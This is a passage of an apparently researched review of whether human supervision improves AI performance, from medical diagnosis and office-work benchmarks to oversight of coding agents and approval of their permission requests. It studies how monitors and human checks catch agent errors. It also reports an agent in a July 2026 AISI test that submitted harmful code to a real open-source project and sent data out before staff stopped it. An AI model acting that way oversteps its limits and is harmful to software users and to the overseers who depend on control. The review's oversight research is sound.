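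The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 mini to decide, after reading only the question, whether it or a person should answer. They gave it written rules based on where people had done better in an earlier study. This was about one point less accurate than using the AI for everything, a difference that could be chance. The rules did not work well on new tasks, which suggests that an organisation would have to learn where its own staff do better than its own AI.

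### Doctors, language models and breast screening

Diagnosis is a decision task, and AI alone is now often better at it than general doctors. If the pattern in the meta-analyses holds, doctors using such an AI should do better than doctors without it but worse than the AI alone.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. The study was published in *Science* in October. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who had textbooks and internet search. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

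These results compare an AI with people who did not have it. None is for physicians using MAI-DxO, so they cannot show augmentation or complementarity. They do show how much the comparison depends on what resources the people may use. According to the Korean news report *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026), physicians without references scored only 22% on the hard cases. In the 2025 version of the study, physicians without references, colleagues or AI scored 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

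Park also reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The cases were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that they did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

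An older randomised trial did include doctors using an AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases. Some, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, and clearly did better than those with it too. The physicians may have used the model poorly, because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had carefully prepared the one for GPT-4 alone.

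The best-known screening trial, MASAI in Sweden, had a more encouraging result with non-generative AI. The software examines a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and returns a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and made the final decision.

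The AI-supported procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for normal reading, and needed 44% fewer readings. The main results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, concerned interval cancers, which are discovered between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial's aim was to show that the new procedure was no worse, and it succeeded.

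The software's task was easier than that of Shi and colleagues' routers. It only had to identify the riskier mammograms, not the ones a radiologist would read more accurately than the software, and a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial is strong evidence that AI can improve on human reading and save work. But no group relied on the AI alone, so the trial doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the software.

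### A day's work with an assistant

Diagnosis and rating tasks end in a single answer, but *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested everyday office work in a simulated organisation. The main difficulty in this work is dealing with other people. For example, a television programmer may have to reschedule a show but must not offer an advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees. One language model plays all the coworkers and checks whether the worker did what the job required and nothing it forbade.

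The researchers had 54 American professionals do some of these simulated workdays. In the main study, 21 of them each did the same eight tasks in random order, using an AI assistant based on OpenAI's Astra 6 for about half of the tasks. In a second study, the other 33 each did three tasks from a set of 28, always with the assistant. The table compares the professionals with models working alone.

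| | 8 tasks: checks met | 8 tasks: whole days passed | 28 tasks: checks met | 28 tasks: whole days passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 39.6% | 6.2% | – | – |
| People with the assistant | 59.6% | 24.4% | 58.7% | 19.8% |
| Astra 6 alone | 70.0% | 8.6% | 85.0% | 46.5% |
| Astra 6.2 alone | 79.1% | 54.0% | 93.7% | 76.9% |

The assistant helped 19 of the 21 people in the main study, which is clear augmentation. However, people with the assistant met a smaller share of the checks than Astra 6 did alone.

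The results for whole days on the eight tasks are different. People with the assistant got everything right on 24.4% of days, nearly three times as often as Astra 6 alone. A day fails if any check fails, so a person who prevents one bad decision can make a large difference to this measure.

This is a weak hint that people and AI complement each other. The eight were tasks on which models mostly failed because of poor judgement, and the researchers had used Astra 6 when selecting tasks that models sometimes failed. On the broader set of 28 tasks, Astra 6 alone passed more than twice as many whole days as people with the assistant. The newer Astra 6.2 was well ahead on both sets.

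The study's conditions also put the people at a disadvantage. They had just arrived at an unfamiliar company, and the clock ran eight times faster than real time, while a model could read any amount in one turn without using extra time. The assistant could not open spreadsheets or documents, although the models working alone could. Some tasks also changed slightly between the human study and the final model runs. The figures for people with the assistant are therefore best read as a minimum.

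People came closest to the models on discretion, such as keeping a confidence or treating a colleague fairly. They passed 56% of these checks, and the eleven models averaged 57%. On technical checks, people passed 69% and the models 95%. People worked with the assistant on most of their workdays. These results suggest letting the AI do the technical work and the person decide what to promise or reveal. The success of this arrangement would depend on people and models failing on different occasions, which similar averages cannot show.

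Whether the pair does better also depends on the person knowing when to step in. Participants overestimated their own scores by 27 points on average, and their estimates were unrelated to their actual scores. If they could not judge their own performance, they may not have known when to trust the assistant either.

### When a combination wins

A person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone when each is right on cases the other gets wrong and the method of combining them identifies enough of those cases. The bird experiment seems to have met both conditions. In Shi and colleagues' study, people and AI were often right on different items, but the routers rarely identified which to use. The two forms of help made matters worse because they left fewer items that only one of the two got right.

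People may add the most when they know something the AI does not, such as a patient's refusal of blood transfusions. Such knowledge also makes it easier to decide whether to overrule the AI, because it gives them a specific reason to do so. Most experiments remove this advantage by giving the person and the AI the same information. They may understate what people add at work, but only measurements in the workplace could show by how much.

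The more accurate an AI is, the less a person can improve on it. If an AI is right 98% of the time, adding a person can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points, though the errors the person corrects could include the most harmful ones.

A trial could settle the question for a particular job, such as diagnosis in an emergency department. It would use cases whose correct diagnosis later tests or follow-up can establish, and randomly assign each one to a doctor working alone or a doctor using the AI. The AI would also diagnose every case by itself, and researchers would record that answer but keep it hidden so that no patient depended on it. A third group of doctors would commit to a diagnosis before a router chose between theirs and the AI's. Researchers should use earlier cases to decide whether the doctor or the AI is better alone, so that a lucky score in the trial does not raise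 the standard that the two together must beat.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose the AI alone is right in 90% of cases and doctors using it are right in 92%, because they correct a wrong answer in 6% of cases and change a right answer to a wrong one in 4%. The researchers would need about 2,000 cases in the group of doctors using the AI to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if each doctor handles many cases. They should also give a second AI model the same chance to review the first one's answers. If the second model improved the answers as much as the doctors did, the gain would come from having a second opinion, whether from a person or a model.

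## What does human supervision add to AI agents?

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge its plan, its actions and their side effects, often after the fact, whereas a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis has only one answer to judge. For example, an agent might move a trip to Tuesday by buying a new ticket and cancelling an old one. If it cancels the wrong booking, a traveller who checks only the new ticket won't notice. An early mistake can also carry over into later steps.

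Agents also give people far more to check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

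### How often agents succeed alone

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

OpenAI made a similar estimate for its own research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October, its agents completed without help 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

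These failure rates are high enough that human help could prevent many failures. But most experiments on human help used agents from 2025, which failed more often and perhaps in ways that were easier to correct.

### Expert feedback on real jobs

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 simple jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, marked the agent's work against them and explained what was wrong. An agent that failed could then revise its work. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion the freelancers had labelled critical or important.

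| Model behind the agent | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Completion rose by 11 to 14 percentage points when expert freelancers helped the agent. Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt, since the table compares a single unaided attempt with an attempt followed by a helped revision. The help was also unusually precise, because the freelancers told the agent which criteria it had missed and then marked the revision against the same criteria. Only failed jobs went back to the agent, so feedback could not make successful work worse. But some failed jobs never got a second attempt, which makes the gain look smaller.

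Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need them. The company's announcement, *Upwork's New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* (Rabinovich, 2025), leads with the largest relative gain, which corresponds to GPT-5's rise of 14 points from a low starting rate. Rabinovich, Upwork's head of technology and one of the researchers, acknowledges that such simple jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on the site, and that the completion rate ignores tone and style.

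### A simulated helper

In *Magentic-UI* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested the effect of helping their own agent system during a task. The help came from a language model acting as the user, which could comment on the agent's plan, answer questions when the agent got stuck and supply a final answer if the agent gave none. The 162 tasks came from GAIA, a set of questions that may require web searches, reading files or running code.

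| Helper | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| A stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| The same model as the agent, with a human-written plan for each task | 51.9% | 10% |

The paper presents this as evidence that even light feedback can help a great deal. But answers to the agent's questions cannot explain most of the gain. The agent asked for help in 10% of tasks, so even if every request had turned a failure into a success, the answers would account for at most 10 of the 21.6 points gained with the informed helper. The rest must come from elsewhere, such as the helper's comments on plans or the 18% of tasks in which it supplied the final answer itself, and so did the work instead of supervising it.

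The researchers call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. But real users can also give bad advice or stop paying attention, so the gain could just as well be smaller than the results suggest.

In a separate hour-long session, 12 people used the system on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. They often edited the agent's plan to add their own preferences. They also used their knowledge of what they wanted and who they were to correct the agent's errors. For example, the agent looked up Monday prices for someone who had asked for a weekend, and assumed that another user did not live in Washington State. Only five of the 12 said they would like to use the system often.

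Anthropic's session data also suggest that the user's expertise matters. Users who seemed to be novices at the task had 15% of their sessions end in success, with evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users at each level from intermediate up. When a session ran into trouble, novices succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work and its estimated value. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

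### What developers check

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes how 17 experienced developers supervised coding agents in mid-2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. They began supervising before the agent did any work. The developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and planned the work with it, sometimes writing the crucial lines of code themselves.

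The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. The researchers think this is because the developers split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. Most supervision therefore happened afterwards, when the developers faced a large amount of code they hadn't written. Each correction added to the work, because the agent might change other parts of the code while fixing the fault, so the developer had to read it all again.

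To cope, the developers trusted the agent's plan and relied on passing tests, the shortcuts that Mitchell and colleagues mention. They also skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, but the interviews can't show how many faults got through as a result.

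### Defects that passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when test results are misleading. They gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke one stated requirement but passed the required tests. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

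In the billing task, for example, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

The researchers traced how far people got in 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| Where the check ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
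| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

People repaired 39% of the defects. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than the required minimum, so most failures came from choosing the wrong check rather than skipping checks. People who asked the agent to check its own code learned no more about what could be wrong with it.

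People's confidence did not indicate whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second. People made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but understood the results better in the second. When their checks exposed the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Their checks also seemed better targeted in the second round, though that change could be due to chance.

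Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. One participant who had failed a task said it made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice could also explain the improvement, because no group did the second round without seeing those results.

Any extra alertness may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, people supervising an agent that usually works will repeatedly become less alert between its failures.

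The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and the rate at which people found them ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular job.

### One scientist and a team of agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examines supervision during real scientific work. One scientist directed a team of Claude-based agents that used an X-ray beam to map thin films of nanoparticles. A lead agent passed tasks to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The work took three sessions and more than 50 hours, and the researchers kept every message.

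Of the specialist agents' errors that somebody caught, the scientist caught 12% in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third. These percentages leave out any errors that nobody noticed, so they are not catch rates in the sense used for human review, and the scientist's share of all errors may have been lower. But the agents may have fixed some errors before the scientist could see them. Language models did most of the labelling, and human annotators confirmed only 62% to 86% of the sequences of events they checked.

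The kinds of problems the scientist noticed may be more informative than their number. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place, but the scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. A specialist agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. The scientist also noticed that the team had drifted towards measuring the wrong crystal structure. The agents tended to find faults by reading code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense.

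The agents also corrected the scientist, who had given them the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

The scientist did more than catch errors. Between 48% and 61% of the scientist's ideas led to a change in the code, compared with 36% to 45% of the lead agent's. That may partly reflect authority, since agents are supposed to do what the person asks. Every session had a scientist, so nobody knows how much worse the maps would have been without one.

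### How people approve agents' requests

Many agents ask the user for permission before each action. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to engage more when they judge a whole approach.

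Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and, at some point, saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they stopped about 5%. Habit or tiredness could explain the drop, though people who got through that many requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

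In this experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Adding human approval would have raised that share to only 89.6%, because people stopped just six commands that the automated check let through.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. A full comparison would need the share of harmless commands that people and the automated check each blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

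As users gain experience, they move from approving each of an agent's actions to monitoring it and intervening when needed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of the agent's turns.

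Anthropic reads this as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). But another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and the data do not measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

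Sometimes the person who steps in has no formal oversight role. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project. A student spotted it and warned the project's maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The institute's security monitoring also raised an alert about data leaving one of its systems, and staff ended all the test runs within an hour. The student's warning helped stop the contribution, but a project that attracted less attention might have had nobody to warn its maintainer.

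### When supervision is worth its cost

Yi and colleagues give a formula for the value a task must have before supervision pays for itself:

*V*\* = (*c*H − *c*L) / (*s*H − *s*L)

Here *c*H and *s*H are the cost and success rate with supervision, and *c*L and *s*L the same figures without it. Upwork's reviewers typically spent about 20 minutes on each round of feedback, according to eWeek's *Upwork Says AI Works Best With Humans*. Suppose their time costs $45 an hour and they check every job once, since somebody has to find the failures. Each check then costs $15, so with GPT-5's gain of 14 points, supervision pays on jobs worth more than about $107. If a better agent gained only 5 points from the same check, the threshold would rise to $300.

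The formula treats a failed job as worth nothing, but an agent can also do damage. If each failure causes an extra loss *L*, supervision is worth its cost when *V* + *L* is above the threshold, so it could be worthwhile even on a $20 job if failure might wipe a customer's records. This assumes that supervision prevents harmful failures as often as harmless ones, which nobody has measured. A supervisor who fixes formatting errors but misses deleted records would raise the success rate without reducing the damage.

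A trial could supply the missing numbers by randomly assigning the same kinds of task to different levels of supervision. A person might approve only the plan, only actions that the agent cannot undo, or every action. Two comparison groups would have no human help. In one, the agent would try again without feedback, and in the other, a second AI model would give the feedback.

As in the field study of reviewers, researchers would log people's time and have independent experts look for missed errors. With agents, they would also need to record how long each agent waited for approval and how many good actions people blocked, and the experts would have to examine complete runs, not just final outputs.

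The trial would need about 1,560 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 46% to 51%. Serious harm is much harder to measure because it is rare. If it occurs in one run in 1,000, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 47,000 runs in each group. Researchers would therefore have to plant dangerous actions in isolated copies of real systems. The supervisors should be people working on their own projects, because they have more reason than paid testers to read a request before approving it.
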